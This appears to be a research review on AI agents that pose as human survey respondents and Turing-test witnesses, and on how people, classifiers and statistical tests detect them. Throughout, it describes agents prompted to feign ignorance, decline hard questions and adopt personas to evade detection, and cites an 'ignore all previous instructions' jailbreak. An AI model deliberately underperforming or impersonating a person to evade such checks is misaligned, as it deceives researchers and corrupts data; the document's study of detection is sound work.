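| Answer an anatomy question | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Solve a calculus problem | 88.3% | 11.7% |
| All six | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The agent was given each of the six tasks under 300 personas. It attempted a task 42 times out of 1,800, and 35 of those attempts were at the calculus problem. Most of the personas that tried had postgraduate degrees, so one would expect them to remember some calculus. A researcher who put all six tasks in one questionnaire and rejected anyone who completed any of them would have caught between 35 and 42 of the 300 personas, or 12% to 14%. The rest would have looked like ordinary people, who also decline such tasks.

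The agent varied the wording of its refusals. Westwood measured their similarity on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The averages ranged from 0.40 for the Constitution question to 0.62 for the Chicago weather question, so a search for duplicated text would have missed most of the refusals.

The 97.7% has a serious limitation, though. Westwood developed the prompt by trial and error on two groups of questions, including the group designed to expose superhuman ability, and froze it only once the agent handled both acceptably. The figure therefore shows that an operator who knows what kind of hard question to expect can get a model to decline it, but it doesn't measure how the agent would handle hard questions its designer had never tried. Operators may often know what to expect, since researchers publish their questions.

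### Attention checks and the digits of pi

Westwood did not tune the prompt on the ordinary attention checks, so they are a fairer test of the agent. It took each of 20 checks 300 times and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed to have visited the moon, gone two weeks without sleep or been elected president.

404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported the 99.8% as how often the agent evaded detection. That is too broad, because the figure covers only attention checks, which are questions that are easy for people and meant to catch those who are not reading properly. Real people do much worse on them. At the survey platform Prolific, Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, recorded an 86% pass rate among 125 participants on a different set of four checks.

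Another item told humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time, and so did seven of nine other models. Plenty of people could type 31415, so the item doesn't rely on difficulty and catches only machines that are honest about what they are. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that browser agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys that were not meant for them.

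### The state capitals

The agent was less convincing when Westwood asked for the capitals of all 50 US states. It got 74.8% right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent and a possible sign of an AI. It scored 95.5% when given personas with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% when given personas who had not finished high school. It correctly named the capital of the persona's own state 90.7% of the time.

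The model had the pattern roughly right, since educated people do know more and most people know their own capital best. It seems to have set the general level of knowledge too high, which is the usual risk with questions that only some people can answer. Westwood apparently did not use the questions about capitals to develop the prompt.

It is still unproven that a score on the capitals question gives away an AI, because Westwood gives no human score for comparison. Gordon makes the same claim as Westwood about the capitals in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, also without a figure. A researcher would need to know how people at each level of education score. Even then, the check would work better on a whole sample than on one respondent. Someone who names 48 capitals may be good at quizzes or may be using a search engine. If 300 respondents average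 37, something is wrong with the sample, but the researcher still doesn't know which respondents to remove.

*Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) suggests that reasoning questions may be better for detecting AI respondents. In that preprint, models given different personas expressed suitably different preferences, but GPT-5's results on questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, did not detectably differ between personas. Westwood's personas did differ by education, at least in what they could recall. So telling a model to imitate a particular person may limit its memory more readily than its reasoning.

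### Hard questions put to people as well

Westwood did not give the six tasks to a human comparison group, and acknowledges this. Some Americans speak Mandarin and some can do calculus, but without knowing how many, nobody can say whether an 88.3% refusal rate on calculus is too low, too high or about right.

Two later studies did include people. Gordon put two reverse shibboleths to the 125 Prolific participants and to five AI agents. Each agent took the survey 25 times with instructions to behave like a human. The questions flagged the agents 47% of the time and wrongly flagged people 31% of the time. Three of the five agents gave the expected "I don't know" more often than people did, and Prolific's purpose-built agent did so most often, 87.5% of the time. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.47 / 0.31, or about 1.5, which would raise a 10% chance that a respondent is a machine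 to about 14%. Prolific has an interest in this result, since it sells a rival detection tool that scored 100% in the same test.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people who took the survey in person and to three commercial agents, ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus. One test, a reverse shibboleth in several parts, flagged 1.4% of the people and more than 40% of the agents, even though the agents were told not to reveal superhuman abilities. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 28, so a flag would raise a 10% chance that a respondent is an agent to about 76%.

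| Study | What the agents' instructions said | Hard-question result for agents | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martherus and colleagues | Nothing about hiding ability | Two of three questions always correct | No people tested |
| Westwood | Show human limitations (developed on these tasks) | 2.3% of tasks completed | No people tested |
| Gordon | Behave like a human | 47% caught | 31% |
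| Zhang and colleagues | Don't reveal superhuman abilities | More than 40% caught | 1.4% |

Differences between the participants may explain part of the gap between the last two rows. Gordon's participants were at home, where they could guess or look things up, while research assistants ran the sessions for Zhang and colleagues in person. The questions also differed. Zhang and colleagues chose their effective tests after seeing the results, keeping those that fewer than 2% of people failed, which makes the human error rate somewhat lower than it would be in a new sample. The comparison still shows that "reverse shibboleth" covers both useful questions and nearly useless ones, and that a researcher can't tell which are useful without trying them on people.

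Zhang and colleagues also tested an enhanced version of Westwood's prompt. They caught every agent that used it without human help, but their typing analysis had already flagged all of these agents, so the result doesn't show whether the hard question would have caught any. The only hint comes from runs in which a person assisted the agent. The typing analysis flagged 63.3% of the assisted Atlas runs, and the hard question caught none of the rest. A flaw in the survey's design may have helped Atlas here, but one would expect the same result if the prompt had succeeded in making the agent hide its abilities.

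One agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance and could practise on them, was never detected, even though it took 22.5 minutes per survey compared with 8.2 for people. It cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Six other agents, whose designers had not seen the survey, all failed. The first agent avoided detection because its designer knew the questions in advance, and the same may be true of Westwood's prompt.

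### When "I don't know" gives the agent away

Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, rebuilt the inner layer of Westwood's agent from the published description and gave it 11 questions from research on cognitive biases. One asks how many different committees of two can be formed from ten people. Another asks whether more English words start with *r* or have it as their third letter. Anyone can attempt these without special knowledge, and a wrong answer is acceptable.

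Of 200 personas, 84 said "I don't know" at least once, while none of the 914 people did. The questions didn't offer that answer, which may have discouraged people from giving it, but the difference is still large. An instruction that helps the agent avoid detection on a Fortran question can make it easier to detect on questions that people are willing to guess at.

Dgani and colleagues thought this would make detection too easy, so they removed the option from the prompt and collected the answers again. They then trained a standard classifier on answers from people and other language models, but not from Westwood's agent. The classifier rated a randomly chosen run of the agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person 98.3% of the time. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) likewise found that agents imitating a whole respondent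 could lower the accuracy of text detectors towards chance but still left traces in their behaviour across the survey. Nobody had tuned Westwood's prompt on the bias questions, though, and an operator who knew the questions could try to do so.

### Taking a survey and getting into a panel

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's evidence doesn't support the claim of an "existential threat". They distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that operates unaided inside a managed panel, where a company recruits and monitors the respondents. Westwood demonstrated only the second. To stay in a panel, an agent would also need a credible account and a long record of participation that raised no suspicion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest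 Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, compares completing a survey from a link to taking money from a piggy bank, and operating inside a panel to taking it from a bank vault.

Rothschild and colleagues submitted their reply in February 2026 to *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's study. The journal rejected it in May, and they then posted it unchanged. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the reputation of managed panels. Their distinction is still sound, and Westwood concedes that an attacker would have to create accounts and get panels to select them. But it doesn't support using hard questions, because any panels that keep agents out do so by checking accounts, devices and identities.

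Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is weaker. Westwood published the code that generates the answers and held back only the scripts that enter them into a survey site. Dgani and colleagues rebuilt the answering part.

In a letter to *PNAS* subtitled "Empirical evidence that AI survey contamination is real and substantial", Westwood and Frederick (2026) audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to identify AI answers. According to Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Westwood and Frederick projected that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. Rothschild and colleagues object that the letter doesn't provide the questionnaire, the sampling method or the analysis, and that routine quality checks would have removed some of the flagged responses.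 Pasted text may also come from a person with ChatGPT open in another tab, so the audit is better evidence of AI-written answers than of undetected agents in a panel.

Westwood and Frederick were answering another letter, by researchers who suspected from response times that bots had entered one of their own Prolific studies. Those researchers have since conceded, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that their markers could not establish that bots had taken part.

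Sehgal and colleagues measured chatbot use more directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these. The true rate could be higher, since three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, or lower, since all of them used ChatGPT at least weekly. The study counts only people who got help, so it doesn't measure how common agents are.

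Estimates of how many survey responses come from agents depend heavily on the platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study led by Gordon that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Gordon thinks the flagged responses came mostly from old-fashioned scripted bots, because the answers were so poor. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, and Westwood pointed out that outsiders cannot examine the detector.

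Zhang and colleagues' five most effective tests flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people they had tested in person. Most of these flags came from the typing test. Of the 893 respondents across all seven platforms in the study, the reverse shibboleth flagged only about nine (1.0%) whom the typing test had not. Verified people failed the same question at least as often, so all nine could have been human.

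## Conversation tests that models pass by seeming less able

In a live conversation, unlike a questionnaire with fixed questions, the interrogator can follow up an odd answer, change the subject or insult the witness. A model posing as a person therefore has to hold back turn after turn without knowing what comes next. Some language models now do this well enough to win the standard three-party game. Most of the evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *PNAS* in May 2026.

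### Five minutes with two witnesses

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had two chats open side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and sent the first message in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to pick the human and give a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and 8 messages.

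Three of the machines were language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The fourth, included as a control, was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules for matching and replacing keywords. A win rate of 50% could mean that interrogators couldn't tell a machine from a person, or that they weren't trying. If they had all been guessing, ELIZA would also have won about half its games.

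Jones and Bergen told each language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the players' instructions, recent news and some local knowledge, such as which psychology courses were on offer. In some games they added a persona prompt, chosen from five candidates in an exploratory study, which told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They delayed every machine's replies according to the length of the incoming message and of the reply, so speed alone was a poor clue.

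The table gives the win rates.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, although the plain prompt set the same goal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. An operator who wants to pass a bot off as a person therefore has to work some of that out for it.

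Without a persona, neither of the OpenAI models did significantly better than ELIZA. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. They expected an AI to be polite and competent, so a crude program that was neither could pass for a person.

Bergen also says that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, which is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The persona prompt changed the model's apparent age, manner and vocabulary at once, and no version kept the slang while removing the mistakes. The comparison shows that the persona as a whole works, but not how much each part contributes.

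### More human than the humans

Jones and Bergen answer the objection that the models passed only because someone told them how. They argue that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially because it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Where the behaviour comes from hardly matters to someone trying to detect bots, since an operator can write a persona prompt in a few minutes.

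GPT-4.5 was taken for a person more often than real people were, which seems paradoxical. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their ideas of how people and AI behave. Real people don't always behave as interrogators expect, and a model with a suitable prompt can avoid behaving the way they expect AI to. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

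If that is right, the result depends on what interrogators currently believe about AI and could change quickly. Once people learn that slang and lower-case typing are easy to imitate, the same persona may start to look suspicious. Operators can also change the persona.

### What the interrogators asked

The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day, job or other personal details. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13% they checked whether the witness was aware of its situation, for instance by asking about the weather or the game's interface. They tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events, in only 12%. These categories overlap because an interrogator could use several approaches in one game.

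Interrogators asked few hard questions in these games. GPT-4.5 got its 73% against people who mostly chatted, and the result might have been different if they had spent all five minutes on state capitals and long multiplication.

Interrogators were most accurate when they did something strange, such as typing random letters or nonsense words, or when they tried a jailbreak, an attempt to override a model's instructions. A typical jailbreak tells the witness to ignore all previous instructions. A person will probably find this funny or confusing, while a model may obey. Such a message tests whether the witness behaves like software rather than how able it is. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

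But few interrogators tried the odd approaches, and those who did were not randomly assigned to them. The people who thought of a jailbreak may have been better interrogators anyway. An experiment that taught the method to a random half of the participants would test this, and Jones and Bergen suggest studying whether such techniques can be taught.

The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions, while the Prolific workers asked more about emotions and more often tried to get the witness to say something taboo. The undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, and the two groups differed most on logic and maths and on current events. The undergraduates may have done better partly because the human witnesses went to the same university and knew the same lunch spots. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the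 time.

### Did the models feign ignorance well enough?

Interrogators' reasons for their verdicts bear more directly on feigned inability. The interrogators most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Others said they could just tell. Verdicts were most accurate when interrogators cited how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or a witness's lack of knowledge. One interrogator judged a witness to be human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know."

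If people and machines had shown ignorance equally often and equally believably, this reason would have led to the right verdict only about half the time. It did better than that, so the witness who seemed ignorant must usually have been the person, which suggests that the models didn't feign ignorance well enough.

However, these accuracy figures pool all the machine witnesses, which were not equally hard to detect. Adding up the results for each witness shows that interrogators were right in only 35% of the 501 games against a model with a persona, compared with 70% of the other 522. A reason can therefore look accurate just because interrogators cited it more often in the easier games, such as those against GPT-4o, which had no persona to suggest what it shouldn't know. The finding is good evidence that ignorance distinguishes people from models that don't hide their knowledge, but it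 leaves open whether GPT-4.5, playing a 19-year-old, hid its knowledge well enough.

### Fifteen minutes, and a test in Finnish

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and a limit of 15 minutes. Nobody could end a game early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

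Over 396 games, GPT-5 had a win rate of 59% and LLaMa-3.1 had 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Extra time was not enough to expose either language model. But GPT-5's lead over real people was marginally significant, and LLaMa's could easily be due to chance. LLaMa's 56% comes from 151 games, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points in each direction.

The extra time may still have helped interrogators a little. With the same prompt and participants from the same platform, LLaMa had won 65% of the five-minute games, nine points more than in the 15-minute games. A drop of that size could be chance, but ELIZA's win rate on Prolific also fell by about ten points. In the original games, interrogators who talked for longer were more accurate against LLaMa, but they were free to stop early, so those who continued may have been more diligent. Within the 15-minute games, the number of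 messages made no difference to accuracy.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether judges could tell a model from a person in Finnish, since a smaller language and culture might be harder for a model to imitate. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Of the 178 assessments they recorded during the games, 37% were right and 39% wrong. The model met the pass criterion that the researchers had registered in advance. These results rule out easy detection in Finnish, but with only 33 decided verdicts, judges who could pick the person 60% of the time might well have produced the same result.

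### How often people are taken for machines

When a machine wins a three-party game, the interrogator has labelled a real person as the machine. This happened in 479 of the 1,023 five-minute games, or 47%. But the rules require the interrogator to call one of the two witnesses a machine, so the figure doesn't measure how often people would be taken for machines if they were judged alone.

Tests with one witness give a better idea of how often people are mistaken for machines. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen in which interrogators judged real people to be human 66% of the time, so they took about a third of them for machines. It also describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a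 bot, so they must have taken human partners for bots less than 32% of the time.

Speech doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to spoken dialogues misjudged about 30% of those between two humans.

These errors make an ordinary person's suspicion weak evidence. In the earlier experiment, the best GPT-4 prompt passed 49.7% of the time, so interrogators correctly identified it as a machine 50.3% of the time. They mistook real people for machines 34% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a verdict of "machine" is therefore 0.503 / 0.34, or about 1.5, which is no better than that of the reverse shibboleths Gordon tried on Prolific.

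Suppose a moderator with this accuracy chats with 1,000 accounts, 100 of which are run by machines. The moderator will flag about 50 machines and 306 people. Banning all the flagged accounts would remove about six people for every machine and leave half of the machines in place.

### Judges who only read the conversation

Moderators often have only a transcript and can't ask questions. Rathi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and new human readers, whom they called displaced judges, assess the transcripts in their inverted test. The readers and models were less accurate than the interrogators who had held the conversations, and their overall accuracy was below chance. The readers and both models judged the most successful GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did real people.

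A much larger study came out in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. Each judge saw one answer or conversation at a time and had to say whether it came from a person or a machine. The results below come from the study's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*

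| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67% | 46% |
| Associating words | 58% | 47% |
| Conversing | 66% | 47% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 61% |
| Naming objects in an image | 53% | 63% |
| Moving the eyes over an image | 63% | 50% |

The two columns average between 52% and 58% on every task, so the judges were only slightly better than chance, even though most of the AI systems were old. Readers classified Blenderbot, an early chatbot, as human in 67% of its conversations with other AIs, but classified conversations between two people as human only 64% of the time. The ability to pass as human does not simply grow with other abilities. In the captioning task, systems that scored well on standard accuracy measures were not reliably better at passing.

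Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on single sentences from the conversations. It correctly identified 65% of the human sentences and 67% of the machine ones, outperforming the human judges, who had read whole conversations. Blenderbot was the easiest system for the classifier to detect but the hardest for people, probably because people attend to whether a conversation makes sense, while the classifier relies on statistical traits of the wording. On conversations with systems that were not in its training data, the classifier did slightly worse than people.

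### Chatbots as judges

If people can't tell, a site might ask a language model to decide. Several studies in 2026 found that models are bad at this and tend to mistake machines for people. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put people and AI agents into group conversations and had both act as examiners. The AI examiners were right 47% of the time and called too many participants human. The human examiners did better, perhaps because the agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. In the speech test in *Human or Machine?*, nine AI judges averaged 45% accuracy and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, while people reached 73%. Several of these models classified most of the dialogues as human.

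*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, October 2026) reports on a study in which seven chatbots, as judges, identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. A judge that nearly always says "human" will produce a figure like this and will also accuse very few real people, so the number of machines it catches doesn't measure its accuracy by itself.

A fairer comparison gives human and AI judges the same conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked each program which of the two witnesses was the person. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78% and GPT-5.5 76%. Two weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-3.5, scored below the 50% expected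 from guessing.

The persona prompt accounts for most of the errors that the two leading language models made.

| Judge | All pairs | Witness without persona | Witness with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The AI judges were close to perfect at identifying a model with the plain prompt. Adding a few lines about slang and shyness to the prompt took away most of that advantage, much as it did with human judges, but GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. Hager and colleagues suggest that this persona fools judges that consider the content of a conversation, while GPTZero measures statistical patterns in the wording, which the persona apparently leaves intact. However, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which both language models identified every time, so GPTZero seems to detect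 language models rather than machines in general.

These scores overstate the programs' accuracy in some ways. Choosing between two transcripts is easier than judging one, and GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77% when it had to classify witnesses one at a time. The best judges are also newer than the models they were judging and may have been trained on those models' output. The interrogators were trying to unmask a machine, so their transcripts probably contain more clues than an ordinary chat would. A site would likely get lower accuracy against a current model with an untested persona.

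### Tougher judges and longer tests

Many critics think a few minutes with untrained judges is too easy a test. In 2014, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the chatbot Eugene Goostman's success showed mainly how easily people can be fooled. After Jones and Bergen released their results, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's *large language models pass the turing test* said people shouldn't claim that AI has passed until it does so under more specific conditions.

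The best-known set of such conditions comes from a $20,000 bet in 2002 between Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus also requires a two-hour adversarial test, in which judges must ask difficult questions designed to favour people, and participants can exchange images and audio as well as text.

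Jones and Bergen reply that their interrogators were competent enough to catch ELIZA in most games, and that tripling the time did not expose the language models. Participants who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, were no more accurate than the rest. Jones and Bergen add that the interrogators had a real person to compare the machine with, which should make detection easier than it is for most people online.

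These replies are a good answer to the claim that inattention produced the result, but a weaker one to a demand for two hours of expert questioning. Fifteen minutes is an eighth of that time, and a person can use chatbots daily without learning how to expose one. Jones and Bergen accept that longer games might be more demanding, and they propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for accuracy and letting them practise with feedback.

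A strict test has to allow for how often people fail as well. If a judge accepts a real person as human two-thirds of the time, as in the short tests with one witness, and three judges decide independently, that person will convince at least two of them with probability

(2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 20/27,

or about 74%. So about a quarter of real people would fail the first of Kurzweil and Kapor's two requirements. Judges who have two hours, and know that three of their four candidates are human, would presumably reject fewer of them. Still, the bet's second requirement, which compares the computer with actual people, is the sounder one.

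Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more often than other judges did and recognised human answers about equally often. An expert's verdict of "machine" is therefore more likely to be right than a layperson's. But these experts read finished answers, mostly from older systems, and couldn't ask their own questions. Ordinary judges improved only slightly after practice with feedback, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

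Live questioning used to be far more effective. In a three-party test on a phone app, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues found that judges identified GPT-3.5 every time. The model sometimes announced that it was an AI when a question was personal or unsafe, and its timing and message lengths differed from people's despite added delays and word limits. It also easily discussed technical topics in chemistry and physics that most people would struggle with, so hard questions could expose it in conversation. In another version, the human witnesses tried to pass as machines, and the judges still identified them all correctly.

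The researchers then switched to LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled. Over 188 trials, the 28 judges no longer detected the machine every time, though they did so more often as the number of exchanges rose towards the limit of eight. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests in which people detected older language models more than 90% of the time. In one, which had no time limit, all but one participant identified GPT-4-Turbo. It is hard to say whether these older models lost because they were weaker, had less effective prompts or faced judges with more time.

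GPT-5 is the newest model tested with live human interrogators in any of these three-party games, and developers have since released much stronger ones. None of the experiments tested a current model with a persona prompt against expert judges who had two hours and a reward for being right. A newer model might have more knowledge to hide over two hours, but it might also be better at predicting what its persona would know.

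## When a machine still does too well: misjudging people and needing to win

Holding back fails when a machine tries to perform at a human level but sets that level too high. It also fails when the machine's user wants a prize, rating or grade that an ordinary human performance would not earn.

### Capability inversion

*Capability Inversion* (Gans, 2025) models the first situation by treating the Turing test as a problem in information design, the branch of economics that studies how to arrange what one party can find out about another. A tester designs the test, and an AI system chooses how well to perform. The system can perform below its ability but not above it, so a system more able than people can pass only if it knows roughly how well people perform.

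Gans uses the term capability inversion for a domain in which the system overestimates people and gives itself away by performing "suspiciously well". The main result is that an AI that significantly overestimates human ability in even one domain can't reliably pass an optimally designed test. Gans concludes that testers should look for the human imperfections that AI systems misjudge, instead of things people do well.

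The result has several limits. An optimally designed test concentrates on the domain where the system is wrong, so the tester has to find that domain and know how well people do in it. A fair number of people must be able to answer the questions, because a machine can safely decline those that hardly anyone can answer. A small overestimate may not show up in a test of reasonable length. A system that can't pass reliably may still pass sometimes, which could be enough for someone who runs thousands of accounts.

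Gans gives two reasons to expect such misjudgements to persist as AI improves. One is that it is difficult to learn about failure from examples of success. People publish solved problems and finished essays and mostly throw away their failed attempts, so a model trained on published text gets too few examples of failure. The other is that AI systems don't share people's bodily experience. A model trained on many descriptions of tiredness, for example, may still be unable to predict how many more mistakes a tired person makes in a column of figures.

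### How many questions an overestimate takes to find

Suppose people answer 40% of a set of items correctly. A machine that could answer all of them aims for 75%, about the share of US state capitals that Westwood's survey agent named. A correct answer is 1.875 times as probable from the machine as from a person (0.75 / 0.40), and a wrong answer is about 0.42 times as probable (0.25 / 0.60). If the answers are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole test is the product of the factors for each answer.

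It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. The natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio measures evidence in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. If people succeed with probability *p* and the machine with probability *q*, each of the machine's answers provides on average

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

nats of evidence that it is a machine. For 40% and 75%, this comes to about 0.25 nats. A likelihood ratio of 100 is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so the tester needs about 18 items. The table shows how the number changes with the machine's aim.

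| Share the machine aims to get right | Evidence per answer, in nats | Items needed for a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.253 | 18 |
| 60% | 0.081 | 57 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 226 |
| 45% | 0.005 | 895 |
| 40% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 0.226 | 20 |

The number of items needed to detect a machine's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that error, much like the number of puzzles in a CAPTCHA. If the machine is 5 points too high instead of 35, its error is one-seventh as large and the tester needs about 50 times as many items, and 900 questions are too many to expect someone to answer to open an email account.

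The machine in the last row is too cautious, and it is nearly as easy to catch as one that aims for 75%.

Eighteen items provide enough evidence only on average. On an 18-item test, the ratio reaches 100 if the witness gets at least 14 right. The machine does this 52% of the time and a person about once in 800 tests. The tester needs about 40 items to catch nine machines in ten at the same standard.

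The tester can also stop as soon as the ratio reaches 100, without fixing the number of items beforehand. Asking more questions gives a person more chances to reach that ratio by luck, but a theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that no more than 1% of people ever will, however long the questioning lasts. When the witness is the machine, the tester would stop after about 20 items on average.

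A ratio of 100 raises a 10% chance that the witness is a machine to about 92%, and a 1% chance to about 50%.

### People who differ, and answers that go together

These figures assume that every person has the same 40% chance of getting each item right. Real people vary, and this can severely limit what the test shows. Suppose one person in ten gets 75% right and the others average about 36%, so that the overall figure is still 40%. A machine that aims for 75% behaves exactly like a tenth of the population. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, however many items the tester uses, because any set of answers is at least a tenth as probable from a randomly chosen person as from the machine. If the chance that the subject is a machine was 10% at the start, the answers can't raise it above 53%.

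A machine that overestimates the average person therefore risks being detected only if few real people perform at the level it has chosen. General knowledge is a poor subject for such a test because some people are very good at quizzes. Mistakes that nearly everyone makes to about the same degree would work better.

Answers from the same person also tend to go together. Someone who knows the capital of Vermont is more likely to know the capital of Maine, so the second answer adds less than the first. For averages, the usual correction is that *n* answers with a correlation of *r* between each pair are worth

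*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. This only approximates the loss in a likelihood ratio, but it indicates the size of the problem. At a correlation of 0.05, a tester needs 171 items to match 18 independent ones. At 0.1, even an unlimited number of items is worth only ten independent ones, so the tester never gets there. Variation in ability is itself one cause of the correlation, so the two corrections overlap and a tester shouldn't apply both in full. Drawing items from unrelated subjects reduces the correlation, but then the tester has to know how well people do in each subject.

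### Learning from recorded mistakes

One objection to Gans is that developers can train a model on records of people's mistakes instead of relying on its guesses about people. Chess offers an unusually good test because those mistakes are on record. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) reports that the open chess site Lichess holds more than 7.5 billion games, which preserve every blunder alongside the rating of the player who made it. Ratings measure strength from results and run from around 500 for weak players to about 3000 for the strongest. A player rated 300 points above an opponent should score about 85%.

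Chess engines have been far stronger than any human for years. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Maia-3, which is designed to predict the move a person would make instead of the best move. It reads the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings, and gives a probability for every possible move. To represent a player's rating, it blends two learned descriptions, one of an imaginary player rated 0 and one of an imaginary player rated 5000. A player rated 1500 is 70% of the first and 30% of the second. The model's training games came from Lichess and were resampled to give all skill levels equal weight.

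Maia-3's most probable move matched the person's actual move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from real games. The previous record was 55.9%, set by a model more than four times as large that also searched ahead. Maia-2, an earlier version, scored 52.0%, lower than GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, which scored 53.7%. The test left out the first ten moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made when a player was short of time.

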